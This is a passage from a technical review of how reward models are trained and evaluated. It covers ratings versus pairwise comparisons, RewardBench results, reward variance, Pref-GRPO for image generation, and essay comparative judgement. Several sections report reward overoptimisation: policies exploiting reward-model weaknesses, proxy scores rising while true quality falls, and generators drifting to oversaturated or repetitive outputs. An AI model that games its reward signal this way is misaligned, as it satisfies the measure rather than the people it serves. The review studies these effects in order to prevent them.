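A developer who wants better score levels could train on ratings instead of comparisons. Comparing the two methods fairly requires both kinds of label for the same answers, which Wang and colleagues collected for HelpSteer2. After rating the two answers to a prompt, each rater chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. Raters could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as too bad to compare. The final set has 7,118 pairs.

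Wang and colleagues then trained several reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The one that learned to predict helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 91.5. They also tried a scaled loss that gives more weight to strong preferences:

−m log σ(r_c − r_r)

where r_c and r_r are the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and m is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a moderate one and 3 for a strong one. This raised the Bradley–Terry score to 92.7, almost level with the model trained on ratings. Combining the two kinds of label worked best. Training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss gave 93.7, and a further adjustment raised that to 94.1.

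RewardBench only compares answers to the same prompt, so it shows near parity in ranking but doesn't measure score levels. The Poolwise experiments measured both. At 1.7 billion parameters, the rating-trained model beat the Bradley–Terry model by only 1.3 percentage points in within-prompt accuracy, which could be chance, but it was clearly better at pooled selection. Two training methods can therefore look equivalent on the standard within-prompt test and still differ in how well their scores compare across prompts.

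Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, found a much larger advantage for ratings, even on RewardBench. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters, using the same two sets of labels. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 83.2 when trained on ratings and 68.7 when trained on comparisons. They write that the gap is much smaller for stronger models, but it was 15.8 points (88.1 against 72.3) for Gemma-2-9b, the highest-scoring model trained on ratings.

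The set-up favoured ratings, however. The rating-trained models went through their data twice and the comparison-trained ones once. The rating-trained models also learned to score five attributes, including correctness and verbosity, and Ahrabian and colleagues combined these scores using the weights that best predicted people's preferences on a separate set of pairs. The models' small size is probably not the main reason for the gap. In the Poolwise experiments, which gave each method the same number of tuning trials, even models with 1.7 billion parameters ordered held-out pairs about equally well with either method (74.5% and 74.8%).

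Comparisons contain information that ratings lack. When two HelpSteer2 answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. One reason is that a five-point scale is coarse. If a rater would give two answers 2.7 and 3.3 on a finer scale, both become a 3, but the rater can still tell which is better. Raters also had to look for small differences because ties weren't allowed. And a preference may depend on something other than helpfulness, such as style.

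The two kinds of label mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in ratings and the strength of the preference. But each contains some information that the other lacks, which may be why the combined models did best. RewardBench can confirm this benefit only for ranking.

### Comparisons between different prompts

Comparisons could also provide information about score levels if they involved answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons in simulations. In the standard version, an annotator compared two answers to the same prompt. In the cross-prompt version, the annotator compared two answers drawn at random from the whole dataset, each with its own prompt. An existing reward model served as the annotator, with errors added to imitate people. The researchers then trained new reward models on 40,000 of these labels and used them to choose the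 best of 500 answers to each test prompt. Cross-prompt comparisons gave better results on both datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

This is because answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt, which makes them easier to compare correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as individual answers vary within a prompt, drawing answers from different prompts doubles the variance in quality. In an example by Sun and colleagues, this raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%.

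To check this explanation, they had the annotating model score ten answers to each prompt. When they trained only on pairs from the middle of the ranking, same-prompt comparisons often produced reward models that were nearly useless, while cross-prompt comparisons worked much better. When they paired the best answer with the worst, the advantage of cross-prompt comparisons mostly disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs were about as similar in quality as the pairs from the middle, so ordinary preference data may have the same problem.

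Comparing responses across prompts should also help determine each prompt's score level, just as a player who visits another chess club links the two clubs' ratings. But Sun and colleagues evaluated their models with best-of-n, which does not depend on these levels. Their results show that cross-prompt comparisons can improve ranking within a prompt, but don't show how much such comparisons improve grades.

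It is also unclear whether people could supply such labels. A reward model can compare any two answers by subtracting their scores, but the labels will include whatever levels it gives the two prompts, whether or not those levels are right. A person would have to decide whether a rice recipe is better as a recipe than some tax advice is as advice, and different people may well use different standards.

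## Experiments that train on a reward score

Most training methods compare only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model can shift all its scores for a prompt by an arbitrary amount and still be good to train on. To find out how well it has to rank, researchers train copies of one policy on different reward models and evaluate the resulting policies without relying on those models' scores. Each run is expensive, so these experiments cover few reward models, and some of the correlations below are based on fewer than ten data points. The same runs also show how training on a score affects how well it measures quality.

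### How accurate a ranker has to be

*RewardBench 2* describes 17 such runs. All began with Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. The researchers trained it with PPO, using a different reward model each time, and averaged each trained model's scores on nine standard tests. The starting model averaged 54.1. Training it instead with DPO, on preference data also used to train the reward models, gave an average of 60.3.

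| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu 3 model, same prompts as PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Same, but trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on a Tulu 3 model, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

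Among the nine reward models in the top row, accuracy made no visible difference to the policy's score. The reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark produced a policy at 60.2, the one that scored 68.5 produced a policy at 59.8, and the best policy came from one that scored 55.5. The correlation is about −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with nine points. Accuracy did matter among less accurate reward models, where benchmark scores of 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 produced policies at 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. The reward model that scored 22.1 was slightly worse than guessing, and the policy trained on it ended almost exactly where it started.

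A plateau like this would be expected if most errors are random, because random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. But the plateau has other possible explanations. All nine policies finished close to the DPO model, so they may have reached the limit of what this preference data could teach a model of that size. The researchers also recorded the best checkpoint from each run, so a policy that reached 60 and then got worse still counts as 60. A developer needs some measure other than the reward score to find the best checkpoint.

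The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. Weakening the drift penalty did not close the gap. The original RewardBench would have misled a developer too, since the same three models had the top scores among all 17 on it.

The cause isn't clear. The best-of-16 test used answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the policy that PPO started with, so these reward models could evidently rank that policy's answers. The cause may be the size of the gaps between their scores, or answers that the policy only begins to give during training. PPO and the best-of-16 test also used different prompts. The benchmark is a much better guide for developers who only want to choose among finished answers. Across 113 reward models, its scores correlated with best-of-16 results at 0.87. For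 PPO, *RewardBench 2* recommends copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model within one's own set-up instead of using the finished model.

### What human voters preferred

Automatic tests may miss what users care about, so Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the trained policies. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored them with nine reward models. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen answer, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. They then used DPO to train a copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs and put the copies on Arena without revealing their identities. Visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days.

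The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores on the scale that chess players use. The policy was rated 1178 before training and between 1172 and 1216 afterward, depending on the reward model. The 44-point gap between the highest- and lowest-rated trained policies means that the higher-rated one should win about 56% of the time. Given the margins of error, four of the nine reward models clearly improved the policy, and four others left it within a few points of its starting level. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

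Frick and colleagues then checked which properties of a reward model predicted these ratings. They had scored each reward model on 16,038 earlier human choices from Arena and on problems with verifiable answers. Within-prompt accuracy on the human choices was the best predictor. Their measures reached a correlation of 0.77 with the ratings overall, and the correlation for accuracy reached 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

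By contrast, a reward model's accuracy at ranking 20 language models predicted almost nothing about the training results. Random errors average out in such comparisons, as they do with translation metrics, so two reward models can rank the language models equally well even if one makes many more mistakes on individual pairs of responses. DPO learns from those pairs, so a reward model that is good enough for a leaderboard may be a poor source of training data.

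Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. The researchers had picked reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the differences between their scores were small and not very informative. The negative correlation therefore doesn't prove that the test is harmful.

These results seem to conflict with the plateau in *RewardBench 2*, but the experiments differ. With DPO, a wrong label directly produces a wrong training example, and each prompt provided just one pair. The nine reward models on the plateau were closely related, whereas Frick and colleagues used reward models from several developers. Votes can also reflect differences in style that standard tests don't measure.

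A test can also predict training results better if it measures what the training is meant to improve. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs in which both answers are good in general but only one meets a particular user's stated wishes. The best reward model was right on at most 76% of the pairs in any subject area. When the goal was to please individual users, accuracy on these pairs predicted the results of both best-of-n and PPO better than earlier tests of personalised reward models did.

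### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers, which lets people check whether they choose for good reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies on three standard tests differed by less than one percentage point. The researchers then used each to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

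In an invented example, a user who froze during a presentation asks for comfort. One answer is kind and the other is clinical. A judge may correctly choose the kind answer but give its easy-to-read bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on this judge may then learn to write bullet points.

Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose reasoning doesn't match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the share was 59% for RRM-32B and 40% for Qwen3-14B. They also report a stricter score, the share of all pairs on which both the verdict and the reasoning are right. RRM-32B gets 30.6% on this score, compared with 74.7% when only the verdict counts.

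Across the trained policies, ordinary accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated with average test results at only 0.37, while the stricter score correlated at 0.95. However, the published figures imply that the calculation included only seven policies, and one of them has a large influence. Without RRM-32B, the correlation is about 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. Checking the reasoning therefore helped mainly by identifying the one judge that failed badly, which is valuable but doesn't show that accuracy is generally a poor guide.

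Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided whether each judge's reasoning matched them, so the stricter score partly measures similarity to Gemini-3-Pro. That model had by far the lowest rate of spurious correctness in the comparison. The researchers checked its decisions against those of human annotators, but two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons.

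A training experiment by Lai and colleagues provides more direct evidence. They trained judges in two ways, rewarding every correct verdict or rewarding a correct verdict only if the reasoning also matched. With the 14-billion-parameter judge, rewarding verdicts alone raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Policies trained with this judge averaged 59.4 on outside tests, up from 53.9 before training, while policies trained with the judge that had to give matching reasons averaged 61.7. Requiring matching reasons gave a similar advantage with the smaller judge (59.7 against 57.6).

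### Why the spread of the scores matters

Even a perfect ranker can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning, because the size of the gaps between its scores affects how fast the policy learns. In the earlier example of a policy with two equally likely answers, a gap of 1 point gave an average update of 0.25. A gap of 0.01 points would give only 0.0025, even though the ranking is the same.

Razin and colleagues turned this into a general result. They compare within-prompt accuracy with reward variance, which measures how far apart the scores are for outputs that the policy actually produces:

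Var[r(x, y)] = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²] = ½ E[(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²]

Here y and y′ are two independent outputs from the policy for prompt x, and r̄(x) is the policy's average score on that prompt. The right-hand side contains only a difference between scores for the same prompt, so a prompt shift does not change the variance. Doubling every score multiplies the variance by four.

If the variance is low, the training objective is nearly flat: small changes to the policy hardly change its average score, so the gradient gives little indication of where to go. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

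V^(−1/3)

where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts at the start. If V is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound holds for the true reward as well as the score used in training. The proof has to rule out the possibility that the gradient starts small and then grows quickly, and it does so by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

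Accuracy doesn't appear in this bound. For any starting policy, Razin and colleagues construct a reward model that orders every pair correctly but makes learning arbitrarily slow, because it gives nearly the same score to all outputs the policy is likely to produce. They also construct one that orders almost every pair wrongly but still trains the policy quickly. It gives a high score to one excellent output and much lower scores to everything else, so the policy soon learns to produce that output.

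The best reward model also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model clearly separates good proofs from failed attempts but gives every failed attempt the same score. A policy that sometimes finds a proof can learn from it, but a policy that never does gets no signal.

These constructions are deliberately extreme, and some of the proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible output. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on real language models too. They treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward and trained five reward models on comparisons it had labelled. The five differed in what share of their training pairs came from the policy itself rather than from other models. They made a sixth reward model by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the scores on a common scale to make the variances comparable.

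| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

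Each of these reward models was used to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The compressed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones did. For about the first two passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly, at 0.94.

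The negative correlation for accuracy comes partly from the experiment's design, which included a perfectly accurate reward model with very little variance. The researchers say accuracy is still desirable. Training tended to go poorly and lead to overoptimisation when reward models were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise more than with the others. Which of the four worked best depended on the starting policy.

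The result may help explain why the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* worked well for best-of-n selection but poorly as training rewards, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, however close together they are. But nobody has reported the variance of these models' scores under the Tulu policy, so this explanation is a guess.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Selecting or training on a score makes it overstate quality. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 16 answers will then score about 2.5 points above average, but its quality will be only about 1.25 points above average. The other half of the gain is luck, because the highest-scoring answer usually has an error in its favour. A company that used the same score to choose answers and to measure progress would report twice the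 true improvement.

In this example, quality still rises. It would fall only if some answers scored well because of an error but were bad in other respects, and the policy learned to produce them. Training makes this more likely because it can push the policy towards kinds of answer that never appeared in the reward model's training data.

The standard way to study training on a reward score comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022). They used one large reward model, the gold model, in place of people, and trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons it had labelled. They then optimised policies against a proxy and plotted both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, then levelled off and in many cases fell.

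They described the gold score's gain with simple formulas. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gain is

d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak in this example corresponds to choosing among roughly 1,400 answers. Larger proxies and more comparison data generally led to higher gold scores.

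The gold model makes these experiments practical, but it is itself a reward model, so the curves show how two scorers diverge and can't reveal an error that both share. Frick and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with verifiable answers. They sampled 32 answers to each question and tracked how often the highest-scoring answer was correct as the number of candidates grew. On a set of programming problems, many reward models gave the highest score to a correct program less often when there were more candidates. These errors appeared without any training, simply from selecting among more answers.

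In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (2025), Sunghwan Kim and co-authors looked for test designs whose results predict how badly a reward model will be overoptimised. They recommend using pairs of answers that differ in little besides correctness, making several comparisons per prompt and including answers from many different models. But the designs that best predicted overoptimisation predicted some other results of training less well, so they advise against designing tests only to predict overoptimisation.

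### How small gaps between images become large

GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of its group. This should keep a small spread from slowing learning, but it also magnifies small, meaningless differences between scores. Pref-GRPO (Wang et al.) reports this effect in image generation, where pictures for the same prompt often get very similar scores.

Suppose four pictures score 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.309. Their mean is 0.303 and their standard deviation is about 0.0035, so their advantages are −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70. Four pictures that score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.65 get exactly the same advantages, although their gaps are 50 times as large. If one picture scored 0.309 only because its colours are more vivid, training will push towards vivid colours as hard as it would towards a real improvement.

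Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight pictures per prompt. When they trained on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the pictures began to collapse after about 160 steps and became severely oversaturated. Training on UnifiedReward, which scores one picture at a time, also raised the score, but the pictures gradually turned unnaturally dark. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group of eight, and its pictures deteriorated sooner, which fits the explanation. But with only two scorers, other differences between them could be responsible.

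Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. In the example, the four pictures win none, one, two and all three of their comparisons, so their advantages become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The vivid picture now has less influence, and training makes the picture that scored 0.302 more likely instead of less likely.

Win rates stop one unusual score from dominating its group. If the four scores had been evenly spaced, converting them to win rates would not have changed the advantages. A lead of 0.001 still counts as a full win, though. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates help partly because they are more spread out than the scores, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the spread in either case.

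Pref-GRPO uses a model that compares two pictures together and reasons about which is better. To separate the effect of win rates from the effect of a better judge, Wang and colleagues also ran a version that computed win rates from UnifiedReward's scores. In the table below, UniGenBench and GenEval test whether pictures match their prompts, and the other three columns are scorers that none of these runs used for training.

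| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparison | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

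Converting the same scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark pictures, but it raised the UniGenBench result by only 0.7 points. Switching to direct comparison added another 5.1 points, so most of the measured gain came with the new judge. The method also tolerated some noise, since randomly flipping 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench result only to 67.9.

Comparing every pair takes more computation. With 8 pictures per prompt, scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3, and with 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

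### Checking with a scorer kept out of training

A common safeguard is to train on one scorer and monitor progress with another. Wang and colleagues monitored progress with PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, which they described as independent measures of quality. But all three scores rose when the generator was trained on HPSv2, even though its pictures became oversaturated and matched their prompts less well. Its score in UniGenBench's style category fell from 83.9 to 75.2. A developer who looked only at these three scorers would have concluded that training had improved the generator.

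The held-out scorers probably share some of HPSv2's errors. PickScore, like HPSv2, builds on CLIP, and *WeGenBench* found that ImageReward can overrate vivid pictures. If several scorers give higher scores to vivid colours, training on one will raise the scores from the others too. Keeping a scorer out of training prevents the policy from adapting to errors that only this scorer makes, but not to errors it shares with the scorer used in training.

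The evidence is limited because the held-out scores rose only slightly, and the claim that the pictures looked worse rests on examples the researchers inspected rather than ratings from a panel. The drop on UniGenBench is stronger evidence, because its automatic judge agreed with the majority of five people on 83% of 400 checks. The held-out scorers correctly ranked the version trained on direct comparisons first, and their only clear mistake was ranking the HPSv2 version above the original generator.

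A scorer that rates one picture at a time cannot detect a loss of variety across pictures. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how reward training affects the variety of a generator's pictures. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to pass GenEval's automatic checks and compared methods once the success rate had risen from 63% to about 95%. They generated 64 pictures per prompt and measured diversity as the average distance between pairs, computed by a network trained to match human judgements of visual similarity.

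Training with existing methods reduced the generator's diversity by 39% to 69%, from 0.302 to between 0.095 and 0.184. When prompted for a zebra to the right of a fire hydrant, the trained generator produced much the same picture again and again. Each picture could be correct and attractive, so its score did not reveal the repetition.

A generator can lose variety without lowering its average score. Suppose it draws zebras in ten different styles, and pictures in every style score 4. If it switches to a single style, its average is still 4. If one style scores 4.01, a generator that maximises its average will draw only in that style. The drift penalty is supposed to prevent this, but Passaro and colleagues found that strengthening it helped only up to a point, after which the generator no longer reached the required success rate.

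They report ImageReward and PickScore but do not use them to detect this kind of failure, because neither measures whether a generator keeps producing nearly identical pictures. Their own method adds a reward that depends on the whole group, for example by favouring pictures that differ from the others for the same prompt. This raised diversity to about 0.20–0.22 at the same GenEval success rate and made each training step 3% to 9% longer. ImageReward and PickScore were about the same as for the less varied generators. A person who rated the pictures one at a time, without remembering the earlier ones, would also have missed the difference.

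## Ways to turn comparisons into grades

A method that turns comparisons into grades may have to add a link between prompts, a unit that represents the same amount of quality on every prompt, or a fixed point such as the lowest acceptable answer. Schools face the same problem when they mark essays by comparing them.

### Marking essays in pairs

In comparative judgement, a teacher reads two essays and decides which is better, without giving either a mark. Software then uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn many teachers' decisions into scores. A teacher's strictness doesn't matter, because it affects both essays equally. The essays usually answer the same question, so chains of comparisons can connect them all.

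Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays about managing river floods. Each judge was asked for at least 150 decisions. In the first three rounds, the software paired essays at random or by their number of wins. After that, it paired essays with similar estimated scores, because comparing an excellent essay with a dreadful one reveals almost nothing. This is called adaptive comparative judgement. The resulting scores had a reliability of 0.97, where

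reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

If the scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared standard error is 0.4, the reliability is 0.9.

Pollitt claimed in another 2012 article that comparative judgement is more reliable than marking with a rubric, or list of criteria. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, think this is probably too optimistic, partly because the evidence came from adaptive pairing. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, had shown by simulation that adaptive pairing can greatly inflate the reliability figure, even to above 0.8 when the data are random.

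Suppose eight essays are equally good and the judges decide every comparison by tossing a coin. The first round produces four winners and four losers. If the software then pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers, the first round is the only evidence about the gap between the two groups, and one group won all four comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model would fit an infinite gap. Real software mixes the essays more, so the gap is finite, but it can still be much too large. With random pairing, first-round winners and losers would keep being compared, and the gap would shrink towards zero.

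Crompvoets and colleagues recommend about 41 comparisons per essay, although the right number depends partly on the number of essays and how much they differ. Whitehouse and Pollitt's study used only about 12 per essay.

A reliable ranking may still be based on the wrong qualities, so researchers also compare it with ordinary marks. Whitehouse and Pollitt describe an Australian study of 30 stories in which the scores from comparisons correlated at 0.92 with an experienced examiner's marks. But the pupils were aged six to twelve, and such a wide age range makes it easier for any two methods to agree.

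### Anchor scripts and grade boundaries

Whitehouse and Pollitt left open how to report the rank order as results. A ranking of 564 essays shows which one came hundredth but not whether it deserves a pass. Scores from separate sessions also can't be compared, because each session has its own arbitrary zero.

An anchor script is an essay with a known score that judges compare with new ones. Suppose an anchor scored 1.0 last year and scores 0.4 this year. Adding 0.6 to all of this year's scores puts both years on one scale. If the scale's unit has changed too, the school needs at least two anchors of different quality, so that it can compare the gap between their scores in each year. Any error in an anchor's score affects every pupil, so it is better to use several.

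Anchors can also stop teachers inflating their own pupils' scores. *A comparative judgement approach to the large-scale assessment of primary writing* (2020) describes how anchoring was used for this purpose when teachers judged the writing of 55,599 pupils in England in 2017–2018. The company No More Marking describes a similar safeguard in *Innovative Assessment for Schools*. Teachers never compare their own pupils' work with work from other schools, but in every fifth judgement they compare two pieces from other schools. If the two pieces come from different schools, the judgement links those schools without giving the teacher a reason to favour either one. Each pupil then receives a scaled score, a writing age and an indicative grade.

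Exam boards can use comparisons to carry a grade boundary from one year to the next. Suppose last year's pass mark was 60, and judges find that scripts that got 60 last year are about as good as scripts that got 55 this year. This year's paper was probably harder, so the board sets the pass mark at 55. The exam board OCR has piloted this use of comparative judgement, and a 2022 special issue of Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Research Matters* includes an article on how marking errors in the scripts affect such exercises. The comparisons only transfer last year's standard, so if last year's pass mark was too low, this year's will be too.

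*WeGenBench*'s anchor-based match applies a similar idea to generated pictures, but it needed separate anchors for each of ten subject areas, and a chatbot receives a much wider range of requests. An anchor answer about cooking rice helps to grade tax advice only if judges can compare the two.

### Win rates against a fixed baseline

Developers often avoid comparing scores across prompts by testing a new system against a baseline, a fixed system that answers the same prompts. A judge compares the two answers to each prompt, and the developer reports how often the new system wins. The baseline gives all systems tested this way a common reference, but the win rate describes quality only relative to that baseline.

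Suppose a system wins 80% of its comparisons with a weak baseline and 40% with a strong one. Its answers are the same in both tests, and you can't tell from either win rate whether they are good enough for users. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the system is 1.39 points above the weak baseline and 0.41 below the strong one, so the strong baseline is 1.79 points above the weak one and should beat it 86% of the time.

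The choice of baseline also affects how large an improvement looks. If a new version raises the win rate against the weak baseline from 80% to 90%, the same model predicts a rise from 40% to 60% against the strong one. Against a very weak baseline, nearly every system would win almost all its comparisons, so their win rates would barely differ.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's scores on two popular benchmarks of this kind: 33.1 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 55.7 on Arena Hard, with the same judge model for both. The benchmarks use different prompts and different baselines, so the gap doesn't mean the model is better at one kind of task.

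A baseline's quality isn't fixed across prompts either. It may be excellent at recipes and bad at tax advice, so a tax answer that beats it may still be poor, and a recipe that loses to it may still be good. Reference centring, which made pooled selection worse in the Poolwise experiments, has a similar weakness.

### Learning from how users react

Ratings of single answers can supply the link that same-prompt comparisons lack. Peng and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Few users rate an answer directly, but their next message may show what they thought of it. In a sample of 10,000 of these follow-up messages, 82% gave no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

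A language model sorted the messages into levels of satisfaction. After the researchers removed unclear cases, about 186,000 answers remained, with labels from 1 to 4:

1. The user rejects the answer.
2. The user points out an error.
3. The user builds on the answer with interest.
4. The user is clearly satisfied.

The researchers trained WildReward on these labels with ordinal regression, a method for categories that have an order but not necessarily equal steps. The model estimates the probability that the label y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The loss for one answer is

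−Σ [1(y > k) · log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k | x))], summed over k = 1, 2, 3

where x stands for the conversation and the answer together, and 1(y > k) is 1 if the label is above k and 0 otherwise. The final score is

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. If the true label is 3, the loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.6 − log 0.9, or 0.72.

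This loss depends on each answer's own probabilities, not on the difference between two answers. Raising the scores of all answers to one prompt would therefore change the loss, so the labels constrain the prompt level. They also give the scale a rough fixed point, because labels of 3 and 4 mean the user reacted well. The unit is less well defined, because the score adds up the probabilities as if moving from rejection to correction were worth as much as moving from interest to satisfaction, while the loss doesn't assume equal steps between categories.

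Peng and colleagues tested the levels on 948 answers from other WildChat conversations, each with a positive or negative reaction. They measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer with a positive reaction scores higher than a randomly chosen one with a negative reaction. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two answers usually come from different conversations, so prompt shifts affect the result. WildReward did clearly better than reward models trained on preference pairs.

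But the test favours WildReward, because WildReward's training labels came from the same collection and a similar labelling process. A scorer could also do well on the test without judging the answer. If people who ask for computer code complain more often than people who ask for poems, giving every answer about code a lower score would raise the ROC-AUC. In the Poolwise experiments, which used ratings from a different source, WildReward-8B was no better than ordinary reward models at selecting answers across prompts.

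Users' reactions can also be wrong. Some people complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found about 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data, and corrected their labels. When they trained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version without this correction, its accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%.

### A nine-point scale with labelled regions

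*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines comparisons with a small number of quality labels. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model gives each answer a probability for every rating from 1 to 9, and the score is the average rating. For a preference pair, training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer:

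P(chosen wins) = Σ P(chosen gets s) · P(rejected gets less than s), summed over s = 1, …, 9

Limiting the scale to nine ratings does not by itself determine the absolute level of the ratings. If the model is certain that the chosen answer is a 3 and the rejected one a 2, the probability that the chosen answer is better is 1, just as it would be for a 9 and an 8. Training on comparisons also pushes chosen answers towards 9 and rejected ones towards 1, even if both are very bad.

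The researchers labelled answers as bad, normal or good and trained the model to score them in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9. The labels help make scores comparable across prompts and set approximate boundaries between bad and normal answers and between normal and good ones. Training can still use comparison pairs without these labels, so developers don't have to grade every answer.

The researchers measured the 32-billion-parameter version's calibration error on RewardBench, using the three quality levels instead of the nine ratings. They grouped predictions by the model's confidence, compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct predictions, and averaged the differences. The error was 26.7% for the original language model, 10.6% after training on comparisons alone and 5.2% after training with quality labels.

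This is better evidence about grading than within-prompt accuracy, but the test distinguishes only three broad levels. In another test, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad answers. The final model mostly scored the good ones between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. Neither test shows whether a 5 on one prompt is as good as a 5 on another.

The labels had mixed effects on ranking. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy on a benchmark of verifiable answers from 66.1% to 67.3% but lowered RewardBench accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%. The researchers suspect errors in the labels, because an AI assigned most of them and people made only simple corrections. More careful human labels for role-playing conversations gave consistent improvements.

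### Confidence in a comparison is not a grade

A reward model can know exactly how likely one answer is to beat another without knowing whether either is good. Peng and colleagues converted the gap between two WildReward scores into a confidence:

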